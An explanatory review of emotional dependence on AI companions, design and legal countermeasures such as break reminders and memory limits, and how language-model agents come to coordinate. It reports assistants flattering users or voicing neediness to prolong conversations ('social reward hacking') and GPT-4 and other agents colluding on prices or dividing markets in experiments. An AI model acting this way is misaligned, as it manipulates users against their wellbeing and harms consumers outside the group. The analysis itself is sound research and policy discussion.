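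### What the assistant should aim for

Giving people what they want is an unreliable goal if the assistant can change what they want, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should aim for socioaffective alignment, which means fitting an assistant to a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the assistant influence each other. They add that a relationship with an assistant can change how well a person thinks it meets her preferences, which makes her feedback less reliable.

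They call the main failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, which can arise without anyone intending it, an assistant uses flattery or affection to get longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing.

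Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that arise within one person, and tie each to a basic psychological need. The first, tied to competence, is a conflict between what a user wants now and what she will value later. A student may want the answer tonight but be glad next year that she had to work it out. The second, tied to autonomy, is whether a user's choices are still her own when the assistant that helps her choose has also shaped her preferences. The third is tied to relatedness, or connection with others. An assistant may relieve a user's loneliness while making the compromises of human friendship harder for her to accept. The paper is theoretical and gives no rule for resolving these conflicts.

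Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, set a lower bar. They look for minimum requirements that a relationship with an assistant shouldn't violate, and leave people free to decide what they want beyond that. They take four values from human relationships:

- **Benefit:** the burdens of the relationship shouldn't consistently outweigh what the person gets from it.
- **Flourishing:** it should leave her room to develop.
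- **Autonomy:** her choices should be informed and free from manipulation.
- **Care:** those with more power should attend to her needs. This duty falls on the developer, since an assistant can imitate concern but presumably doesn't feel it.

Chatting with an assistant every evening for pleasure may violate none of these. An assistant that claims to have missed a user while she was away violates them much more clearly, and Manzini and colleagues say developers shouldn't design assistants to create emotional dependence in this way. They also want developers to test for dependence and work out how to respect consent over time, because a person who accepts the terms on her first day can't foresee what the relationship will become.

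### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

*Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that Anthropic uses to train its assistant, treats reliance as acceptable when it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". A blind man who has an assistant read his post to him every day relies on it heavily, but he would probably endorse that reliance. Anthropic's own example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If that person had said they wanted to improve their programming, giving them finished code might not serve them.

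Manzini and colleagues similarly distinguish the preferences people reveal through clicks and ratings from their ideal preferences, meaning what they would want if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Developers train on revealed preferences because these are much easier to collect.

The test is weaker when the interaction has shaped how the person reflects on it. A widower who talks to an assistant every night may find, after a year, that phone calls with his brother have become tiring by comparison. He may sincerely endorse the arrangement, but partly because the assistant has changed what he expects from company. Such changes can begin within a month, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it.

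An endorsement can still count even if the assistant might have influenced it, since a long marriage also changes what people want. Kirk and colleagues suggest a better test, which is whether people would still endorse the relationship once they understood how it influences them. The widower could also say at the start what he would regard as too much. If he contradicts this later, while using the assistant every night, there is reason for concern.

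The assistant has to guess what the user would endorse from a conversation it helped to shape. Asking the user directly would at least let them correct a wrong guess.

### A less relationship-seeking manner

The most direct change is for the assistant to stop using endearments, claiming to have feelings and inventing life stories. According to AI News, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be warm and helpful without forming emotional bonds, and warns that fictional backstories could lead to "unhealthy dependence and confusion". Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists as a model, because their professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

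Making an assistant less warm is the change with the best evidence of an effect on users. In the month-long trial of warm and cold assistants, people became less attached to the cold ones. But attachment was highest at moderate warmth, so toning down a very effusive companion might make people more attached to it. The trial also fixed each assistant's manner from the first day, so it doesn't show what happens when an assistant that someone already loves becomes cooler. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people would experience this as a loss.

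A written instruction from developers to be less affectionate may not last, because users can talk a model out of a manner it has only been instructed to adopt.

### Disagreeing when there is a reason to

Manzini and colleagues worry that people whose assistant never disagrees with them will stop questioning their own assumptions and expect friends and family to be just as agreeable. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid sycophancy, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress.

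An assistant may not need to argue much with people to reduce their reliance on it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people preferred advice from friends and family more strongly with a neutral assistant than with a sycophantic one. Actively pushing back may also make people less certain, but this helps only those who were wrong.

In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses were less useful than random ones. An assistant that avoids flattery should therefore base its disagreement on evidence rather than disagree constantly.

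A company that removes flattery from its assistant may lose users, since many people prefer a sycophantic assistant when they can compare it with one that isn't. In its account of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment matters most when users prefer a less helpful reply.

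### Telling people what the assistant is

An assistant can also state its limits, for instance that it has no feelings or may not remember this conversation. This should help someone who is acting on a false belief. For example, a man who stays up because he thinks his AI companion will be lonely without him loses that reason once he learns that it can't feel lonely.

Many people become attached to an assistant without mistaking it for a person. Kirk and colleagues recount the story of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew it was a program. After a few exchanges, she still asked him to leave the room. The story is only an anecdote, but Manzini and colleagues also point to research in which people perceive human qualities in machines largely involuntarily. Reminding users that an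 assistant is a program can therefore correct a false belief and still leave this involuntary response unchanged.

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about ChatGPT's manner, defends letting it answer "I'm doing well" to small talk because constant reminders that it has no feelings get "old and distracting". People may also stop reading a notice that appears every time. Stating a limit when it affects a decision, such as when a user asks whether the assistant will always be there, seems more useful than repeating it.

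### Encouraging contact with other people

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage human connection when a conversation suggests emotional reliance. In OpenAI's sample exchange, a user says she likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks her, says it is there to add to what people give her, not replace it, and tells her that people can surprise and challenge her.

In the same reply, the assistant also offers to be available at any time and ends by asking what makes talking to it easier than talking to people. The question could reveal a problem she can work on, such as fear of being judged, but it also gives her a reason to send another message. The offer reminds her that the assistant is always available, which is the quality people find hardest to match. A grader that checks whether the reply encourages human contact could approve it even if its main effect were to prolong the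 conversation.

Anthropic is less prescriptive. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the company wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic avoids a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help, because it worries that training a model to follow the rule even when it doesn't serve the person could teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to, and that this attitude could spread to other situations.

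Practical help with contacting other people may work better than a general suggestion to do so. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. Many of the adults had used AI because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone. The experts considered human connection essential. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that an assistant should be a bridge to that connection, reducing any intention to do harm and making the person readier to take a positive step. For example, an assistant could help a lonely user write to an old friend and ask the next day whether she sent the message.

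The survey shows why people turned to AI, but not whether bridging works. Its respondents came through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so they may have been more willing to seek human help than other people in a crisis. The best reason to expect a benefit is the removal trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks socialised more often. However, encouragement from an assistant that remains available may do much less than removing the assistant.

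### Training and testing against emotional reliance

All of these changes depend on training, and companies need some way to check that the training worked. OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to emotional reliance that separates healthy engagement from exclusive attachment, used it to teach the model and then scored replies against it. It reported these results for the version of GPT-5 that it released in October 2025:

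| Replies tested | Who judged them | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer fell short of the guide |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated graders | Previous GPT-5 | 97% complied, up from 50% |

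Replies probably improved, since all three measures show an improvement, but its size is much less certain. The automated score mostly shows how well the model learned OpenAI's guide, because OpenAI used the same guide for teaching and grading. The clinicians' result is better evidence that replies improved by an outside standard, although the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had built. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, compared with the 50% expected if each had approved half of the replies at random.

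OpenAI's announcement gives the clinicians' result only as a relative change. A 42% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 60% to 35%, or from 10% to 6%. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

None of the three results measures what happened to users. A user could receive many replies that comply with the guide, each mentioning her friends, and still talk to nobody but the assistant. To find out whether the new version reduces dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the old or new version and track their sleep, their contact with others and how hard they find it to stop using the assistant.

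Since late 2025, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in the baseline safety tests it runs before releasing a model. In the version OpenAI described in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety, other language models check whether a reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. The tests make it harder for a new model to get worse unnoticed, but they set only a minimum standard, which a reply can meet without doing anything to reduce reliance.

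### When nobody else is available

An assistant that is less warm and repeatedly mentions other people may drive away users who have nobody else. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people valued AI particularly when professional or social support was unavailable, and that those with small social networks or a history of difficult relationships especially wanted support without social consequences.

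*Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Shi, 2026) examines this problem in isolated older adults. For example, a woman of 80 might be unable to leave her home easily and have a daughter who works long hours. An assistant that is always patient and never asks for anything gives her the company she wants, but as she gets used to it, she starts to judge people by its patience. Her daughter, who is sometimes tired or late to call, begins to seem unreliable, and the woman turns to her less. Shi calls this the "authenticity paradox": the better the assistant meets her emotional needs, the more it may weaken the human relationships it was supposed to supplement.

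Shi's paper is conceptual and has no participants of its own. It draws on interviews in which older adults said they turned to AI because people close to them were unavailable, or because they feared being a burden or losing their dignity. These interviews support the early steps of Shi's account better than the later ones. Participants in the sycophantic group of Ibrahim and colleagues' study were slightly less satisfied with human contact, which weakly supports the later steps, but they weren't a sample of isolated older people.

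Even if the paradox is real, common safeguards can fail the woman in this example. If she is upset at two in the morning, advice to call a friend reminds her that she can't. Shi cites research in which users took such redirections as rejection. An assistant may also react to a worrying phrase and interrupt before she has finished explaining. Formal help is often missing too. Ajmani and colleagues report that half of American adults who need mental health services receive no treatment, and that few people call a crisis line when a referral appears out of context, although the lines do help those who call.

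Shi's remedy is "bounded alignment", which means making an assistant good enough to help but deliberately limited, to leave room for other people. It would state its limits openly and let users control the pace of a conversation. Shi also suggests that it might not be available at all hours, so that people sometimes have to look elsewhere. This conflicts with Shi's account of when assistants are most valuable, which includes late at night when everyone else is asleep. An assistant that was unavailable at two in the morning would leave the woman alone without making her daughter any easier to reach. It would make more sense for the assistant to listen then and help her plan a call for the next day.

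The objection to cold assistants is weaker if an assistant can be kind without seeking a relationship. Chen's measure of relational positioning is based on the assumption that it can, and people in the month-long trial found cold assistants about as helpful as warm ones. But an average across a broad sample of adults could hide harm to a small number of people who have no other support. Developers should check how those people respond before making every assistant more distant.

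### Who decides what healthy use is?

The woman may want comfort, her daughter may worry that she is becoming dependent, and the company may want her to keep subscribing. Shi argues that no technical measure can settle whose view should prevail. Taking control away from her when she is distressed can harm her, especially if she is already losing control over other parts of her life.

Researchers also disagree about which changes would limit dependence. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where 13 researchers sorted assistants' features into those to keep, those to turn off and those they were unsure about. They clearly flagged only a few as risks, notably human-likeness and sycophancy. Even then, some wanted developers to curtail these features, while others thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive assistant.

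A company overrides a user's judgement less by restricting how its assistant behaves than by restricting what she may discuss with it. She loses little she would miss if the assistant can't beg her to stay, but a great deal if it refuses to talk about her grief. Anthropic warns Claude against both fostering excessive reliance and being paternalistic, but it lets businesses that build products on Claude rule out emotionally difficult subjects, even when a user asks to discuss them.

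Some users want an assistant that says it misses them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks rules by who can override them, which offers a way to think about how much choice to give these users. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rules at the top. Users can change some of the defaults below these, but only by saying so explicitly. Context alone, including the user's history, can override the guidelines at the bottom.

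If a company made its rule against encouraging dependence only a guideline, months of affectionate messages could gradually override it without the user ever deciding to drop it. Requiring her to choose explicitly would respect her wishes and give her a chance to think about them. It wouldn't protect someone who is already dependent and would choose the more affectionate version at once, so the company would do better to ask before the attachment forms.

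## Do breaks, time limits and memory limits help, and where are they required?

A company can also limit people's contact with an assistant without changing the assistant's manner. The company can prompt people to take a break, cap the length of a session, make it easy to leave, remind them that they are talking to a machine, or restrict what the assistant remembers. California, New York and China now require some of these measures, although there is very little direct evidence that any of them reduces dependence.

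### Shorter sessions and longer gaps

In the simple model of accumulation, a break prompt mostly reduces what each session adds. Someone who stops at nine instead of eleven spends less time with the assistant that evening, but a ten-minute pause leaves hardly any time for the effects of earlier use to fade.

A long break lets more of a habit fade than a short one. Suppose a person talks to an assistant every day, and her habit has levelled off but would fade by 2% a day without use. Two weeks away removes about a quarter of it. If she returns to her old routine, she regains half of what she lost in about five weeks. Zhao and colleagues tested a break of this length, so the small drop in loneliness they found is a poor guide to the effect of a pop-up that people can dismiss in a second.

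A session cap ends the session, while a reminder only suggests taking a break. It also makes each session add less to dependence or influence, but the user can start another session. Someone who used to talk for two hours every evening can have two one-hour sessions instead. A daily cap on total time would prevent this, though they could still open another company's app.

An easy exit saves the time the assistant would have kept the user talking after they tried to leave. Judging by De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this is probably very little. The guilt that makes leaving hard may matter more, and a log-out button doesn't help much with a sense of obligation that has grown over weeks. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that frequently voiced needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure it that she loved it.

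Namvarpour and colleagues propose that people should be able to leave without emotional pressure, and that an assistant should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when they do. Their proposal, which they haven't tested, is mostly about how the assistant behaves.

### Limiting what the assistant remembers

Memory limits can act on any part of the model. An assistant that stores nothing carries less forward from each session, one whose memories expire after a month loses more over time, and deleting all memories resets the record. None of these limits directly changes the person's habits and feelings.

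Namvarpour and colleagues think an AI's memory of personal details and a shared history can deepen emotional bonds, so they want users to have clear ways to delete memories and start afresh. The best direct evidence, a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, only weakly supports the idea that memory deepens bonds, because it made little difference to attachment.

Deletion may change the assistant more than the person. Chen's experiment suggests that a user whose companion has become possessive might get a better-behaved assistant by clearing the conversation, even if she missed the companion just as much.

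Limiting an assistant's memory also has drawbacks. A man who has told an assistant about his wife's death may not want to explain it again every month. Letting users choose what to delete avoids this, but users who are strongly attached to a companion are probably the least likely to delete its memory.

### Tests of other interruptions

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to break prompts or session caps on an assistant. Two short studies tested other kinds of interruption.

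*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that uses a second model to check ChatGPT and Claude conversations and warn the user about possible problems. Participants saw the warnings for about a week. The study compared different weeks, so the differences could be due to changes in what people used the chatbot for, or to their growing awareness that researchers were studying its risks. The study didn't establish that the warnings changed anyone's later behaviour. The researchers recommend cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear, which suggests that people may soon stop paying attention to a notice with the same wording every day.

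In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately inconvenient chatbots. One hid each reply and showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. Another required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the prompt's length. A third answered only with questions.

With all six, the tasks took more time and effort than with an ordinary chatbot, but people felt more strongly that the writing was their own. The effects on their memory of the material were mixed. The results suggest that friction can keep someone involved in a task, but the researchers didn't test whether it makes people need the chatbot less.

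Chen and Gero's design work also showed how easily people can get round a limit. People could pad their prompts to reach the 20-word minimum, so Chen and Gero added a check for repetition. They also had to disable copying and pasting in the chatbot that hid its replies. A company that capped sessions would face similar problems, because users could open second accounts or switch to rival apps.

Chen and Gero rejected long lockouts because these seemed disproportionate to a short exchange and could feel like punishment. But their goal was for people to use a chatbot more thoughtfully, not less often, and they accept that long delays may be appropriate when the goal is to help someone stop.

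### What carries over from social media and gambling

Most evidence on break prompts and time limits comes from social media and phones. Chen and Gero summarise studies in which reminders of a person's goals, time limits, lockouts and delayed access reduced distraction and mindless scrolling or made use more intentional. The same studies often found that users were annoyed and frustrated. In Allcott and colleagues' smartphone experiment, people used their phones less when they could set limits on their own future use.

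These results probably carry over best to people who use an assistant out of habit and wish they didn't, such as a student who keeps opening a chatbot when she means to study and may welcome an interruption. But someone who opens a companion app for comfort has a reason to continue and can dismiss the prompt.

The social media studies also measured outcomes such as time, attention and intentions. Less time doesn't necessarily mean less dependence, since a user could spend twenty minutes less with a companion each evening and still feel unable to do without it.

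Online gambling sites use similar pop-ups, but a gambler's expected losses grow with every hour of play, so a shorter session directly limits the harm. An hour of conversation with an AI does no such predictable harm, and may even help the person. So even strong evidence that pop-ups reduce gambling would be a weak basis for predicting their effect on emotional dependence.

### Could a reminder hurt a lonely user?

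A reminder that the assistant isn't human is meant to reduce how much each session adds to the user's attachment. Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published the opposite view in February 2026, as described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell their classmates. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

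They also worry that a reminder could cause distress. Some people who get support from a chatbot are sad that it isn't human. Someone who feels that only their chatbot supports them may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo fears, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

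Both sides agree that most users already know they are talking to an AI, but they disagree about the effect of reminding them mid-conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo offer an opinion and did not test reminders. Their evidence that this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment is good reason to doubt that reminders help, but it doesn't show that reminders do harm. One young person's final message also can't show that a reminder would make suicide more likely.

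Their argument is still a reason for caution, since an average effect could hide harm to a few isolated people. Timing probably matters too. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and want research on when to send or withhold them. A reminder at the start of the day is likely to be safer than one that appears while someone is describing her despair.

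### Who the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes, among other things, bots that companies use only for customer service, productivity or technical help, so a general-purpose assistant that also provides emotional support could be covered.

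New York's definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

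A company could probably avoid the New York law by removing any one of those three features. Removing unprompted emotional questions might benefit users, but if the company removed memory instead, the law would no longer apply and people could still become attached.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published China's rules in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules apply to services that imitate human personality and offer the public ongoing emotional interaction (full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). Work assistants, educational tools and customer service are exempt unless they involve such interaction, so whether the rules apply depends more on the content of the conversations than on how the company markets the product. This approach fits the evidence better than New York's exclusion does, since many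 people became attached to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

### What the laws require

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Reminders for adults | Not human, only if a reasonable person could be misled | Not human, at the start (at most once a day) and every 3 hours | AI label; check on time every 2 hours; AI notice on signs of dependence |
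| Extra rules for minors | Take a break and not human, every 3 hours, if the company knows their age | None | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; special mode with time limits |
| Exit | No duty | No duty | Must stop promptly and not obstruct leaving |
| Deleting chats | No duty | No duty | Users can delete chat records |
| Who enforces | Injured users, by suing | Attorney general | Government regulators |

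The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the current text of the reminder rule, requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, not advice to take a break.

California's three-hour reminder includes both messages, but it applies only to users whom the company knows to be minors. The law doesn't require companies to check users' ages, so a company that doesn't know a user is fifteen doesn't have to send her the reminder. The law does require companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

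China's rules go further for children. Companies must take effective measures to identify minors, then switch them to a special mode or take other steps that state rules allow. Parents can receive risk alerts, see how their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. Companies can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

China is also the only one of the three that regulates what a service does when a user asks to leave. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice or by typing a keyword, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep her there. This seems to bar a companion from begging a user to stay after she asks to log out. It is less clear whether an ordinary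 "good night" counts as a request to leave.

The right to delete chat records comes from an article on data protection, not dependence, and the article doesn't specify whether the right covers summaries the assistant has made from those records. The same article restricts training on users' sensitive personal conversations without separate consent, which could slow accumulation through training.

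### Enforcement

Under California's law, someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York gives users no such right, as Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

Chinese regulators can issue a warning, order a company to correct the problem and require it to suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, roughly $28,000, if the violation harmed someone's life or health. That is less than New York's maximum penalty for two days of violations, so an order to stop the service is a much stronger threat to a large company than the fine.

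The rules that grant these powers are too recent to have much of an enforcement record. From July 2027, California will require annual reports on referrals to crisis services and protocols on suicidal thoughts, but not on whether reminders get teenagers to take breaks.

### What a timer can't tell apart

Suppose one person talks to a companion for an hour every night because she can't sleep without it. She spends 365 hours a year with it but never triggers a two- or three-hour timer. Another person spends five hours one Saturday a month writing an adventure story with a chatbot character. He spends only 60 hours a year, but a three-hour timer interrupts him 12 times and a two-hour timer 24 times.

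*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, supports the objection that session length is the wrong measure. How often people turned to a chatbot, and how their use changed over time, appeared to be better indicators of possible dependence than how long each session lasted. The study compared people's own reports of their use and of how dependent they felt, so it can't show that frequent use causes dependence.

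The objection is stronger against a cap than against a reminder, because a cap would stop the writer in the middle of his story, while a reminder takes only a few seconds. A timer also avoids the privacy problems of checking people's conversations for signs of dependence. The exemptions for work tools already spare many people who use AI for long periods. Even so, a reminder does little for the people at risk if it rarely reaches them.

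China's rules add a second trigger that addresses this weakness. When a company finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them prominently that the content is AI-generated. This could reach the woman who talks for an hour every night, but the company would have to monitor her conversations or habits to detect her dependence. If dependence is as rare as OpenAI's figures suggest, most of the people it flagged would probably not be dependent. The required reminder is also the kind that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think could hurt an isolated user.

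According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required reminders every three hours for all users, not just minors. The final law contains neither provision. Restricting encouragement would address the cause more directly than reminders do, because it would reduce how much every session adds to dependence, including sessions too short to trigger a reminder. It would also be harder to enforce, since a court can check whether a notice appeared more easily than whether a friendly question was meant to prolong a conversation.

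China's rules keep provisions of this kind, which forbid companies to flatter users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages their real relationships. Companies also may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. These prohibitions fit the evidence on manner and incentives better than the timer does, though regulators will have to decide how much flattery is too much.

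### Rules that change with the evidence

Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, argue that fixed rules suit this technology poorly. Detailed rules can quickly become outdated, while broad principles lead to inconsistent decisions, especially when society hasn't agreed on what a proper relationship with an assistant is. Regulators also tend to assess products before release or at set intervals, but the harm may build up gradually between assessments.

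AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026) proposes regulation based on outcomes, meaning observable effects on people's behaviour and wellbeing. Researchers would follow users over long periods, combining interaction logs with interviews or diaries, and keep adding results to "living evidence reviews" that policymakers could consult. Pi gives the example of a six-week study in which an educational AI raises test scores, which would reveal almost nothing about students' motivation or critical thinking over a whole semester.

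Pi and colleagues' proposals come from a UK workshop with 13 specialists from universities, regulators and other organisations. The workshop served more to gather ideas than to test them. Pi and colleagues report little disagreement, but most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory, and few were building the tools.

Its participants thought policymakers favour quantitative evidence and concrete measures that fit into existing rules, which may help explain why timers became law before anyone had shown that they work. "Every three hours" is easy to write into a statute and to check, even though the number has no clear basis in research on assistants.

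Regulating outcomes directly would also create difficulties. A regulator would need a comparison group before blaming an assistant for its users' loneliness. Companies need to know in advance what the law requires of them. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that frequent updates make studies hard to repeat. A company may replace an assistant before a year-long study of it ends.

A more practical version would keep a specific duty but let a regulator change its details. Companies could randomly assign adult users to different reminder times or wordings, or to no reminder, and report the effects on use, distress and contact with other people. The regulator could then drop reminders that had no effect or that upset isolated users. Such trials would need independent oversight and a way to end them early, given the concern about suicide.

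In China, services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must already carry out safety assessments that cover how long people use them, and provincial regulators review the reports every year. But the rules don't require companies to compare different reminders, and they fix the interval between reminders at two hours.

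## How do agents that keep interacting come to coordinate?

Breaks and reminders, if they work at all, depend on a person who can stop, and there may be no person in an exchange between agents. Agents that meet repeatedly can come to coordinate without being told to, which is sometimes useful and sometimes harms other people. Long before anyone built agents from language models, economists had a theory of when such coordination can last.

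### When cooperation pays

Suppose two agents set prices for competing shops. If both keep prices high, each earns C = 10 per round. If both compete, each earns N = 5. An agent that undercuts while the other keeps its price high earns D = 15 in that round.

Undercutting is profitable if two agents meet only once, but if they keep meeting, the undercut agent can respond by competing in every later round. Whether this threat deters undercutting depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much next round's profit counts compared with this round's. δ can also stand for the chance that there is a next round.

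Keeping prices high forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now and N in every later round, or D + δN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With these numbers, the threshold is (15 − 10)/(15 − 5), or 0.5.

| δ | Value of keeping prices high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
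| 0.8 | 50 | 35 |

Cooperation can last if each round has at least an even chance of leading to another. But competing in every round is also stable, however patient the agents are, because an agent that raises its price alone only loses customers. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will come to cooperate.

The threat also works only if the other agent notices the undercut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, let ρ stand for the chance of detection, and the condition becomes

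δ ≥ (D − C)/((D − C) + ρ(C − N))

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 when the rival notices every undercut to 0.67 when it notices half, and to 0.83 when it notices a fifth.

Neither formula has a term for anyone outside the group. The same condition therefore supports both cooperation that most people would welcome, such as two agents with fishing boats limiting their catch so that the stock can recover, and collusion between sellers that harms their customers. Heydari writes the value of letting agents communicate as roughly k − χe − c, where k is the benefit of working together better, e is the harm to outsiders, χ is the weight given to that harm, and c is the cost of communicating. One channel can carry both kinds of coordination, so a designer who closes it to reduce e may lose k as well.

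### How a population settles on a convention

Agents can coordinate without threats when each does best by matching the others, as drivers do when they all keep to one side of the road. Nobody gains by deviating from a shared convention, but this doesn't determine which convention the group will adopt.

Researchers use the naming game to study how agents come to coordinate. In each round, two members of a population each pick a name for the same object and succeed if the names match. After a success, a player drops the other names it had been considering. A name that happens to succeed early is therefore used more often, which makes it succeed more often, and it can spread until everyone uses it.

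Ashery and colleagues ran this game with populations of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Shared conventions formed, and some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents initially showed no preference between them. If conventions arose only from chance early matches, each name should become the convention about equally often over many runs. This collective bias may arise because agents respond differently to success or failure with different names, which a test of one agent's first choice can't detect.

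Critics objected that models might reproduce what their training text contains about such games, and that it is trivial for a model to repeat a name once the rules have removed the alternatives. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the game's rules are standard and that the interesting results concern the group. This answers the second objection well, since a rule about one agent's memory doesn't determine which name a population will favour. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a model that had learned the published results might reproduce them. It matters less to someone operating a group of agents, because a convention has the same effects wherever it came from.

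Ashery and colleagues also found tipping points, at which a small committed minority overturned an established convention. A simple calculation, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone uses name A except a minority that always uses B, and everyone else picks whichever name most of their last five partners used. If the minority is 15% of the population, a few others happen to meet mostly B-users and switch, but the share using B levels off at about 20%. If the minority is 25%, the share using B rises from 25% to 33%, 40%, 49%, 61% and 77% in successive steps. The committed minority is still only 25% of the population, but enough others happen to meet mostly B-users and switch that B becomes more common, which leads still more to switch.

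### Sellers that stop competing

Pricing involves both problems, because sellers have to find a common high price and then resist undercutting it. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can do this without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Their prices rose above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions affected the size of the increase, and the agents' written plans expressed concern about price wars.

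Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents choose how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. The agents couldn't communicate. Each saw data from the previous 15 rounds and its own notes, but not the other's profits.

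In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent took one good and left the other to its competitor. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Many of the six models divided the markets, though only a few restricted production enough to harm consumers. Each agent had lower costs for one of the goods, so some specialisation made economic sense, but the agents also divided the markets when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

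The repeated-game condition helps explain why the division lasted. From the study's demand and cost figures (with costs of 40 and 50), an agent earns about 1,444 per round when both compete and 1,800 when each has one market to itself. Entering the other market would raise its profit to 2,000 for one round. The threshold is therefore (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444), or about 0.36, so keeping the division requires less patience than in the earlier example.

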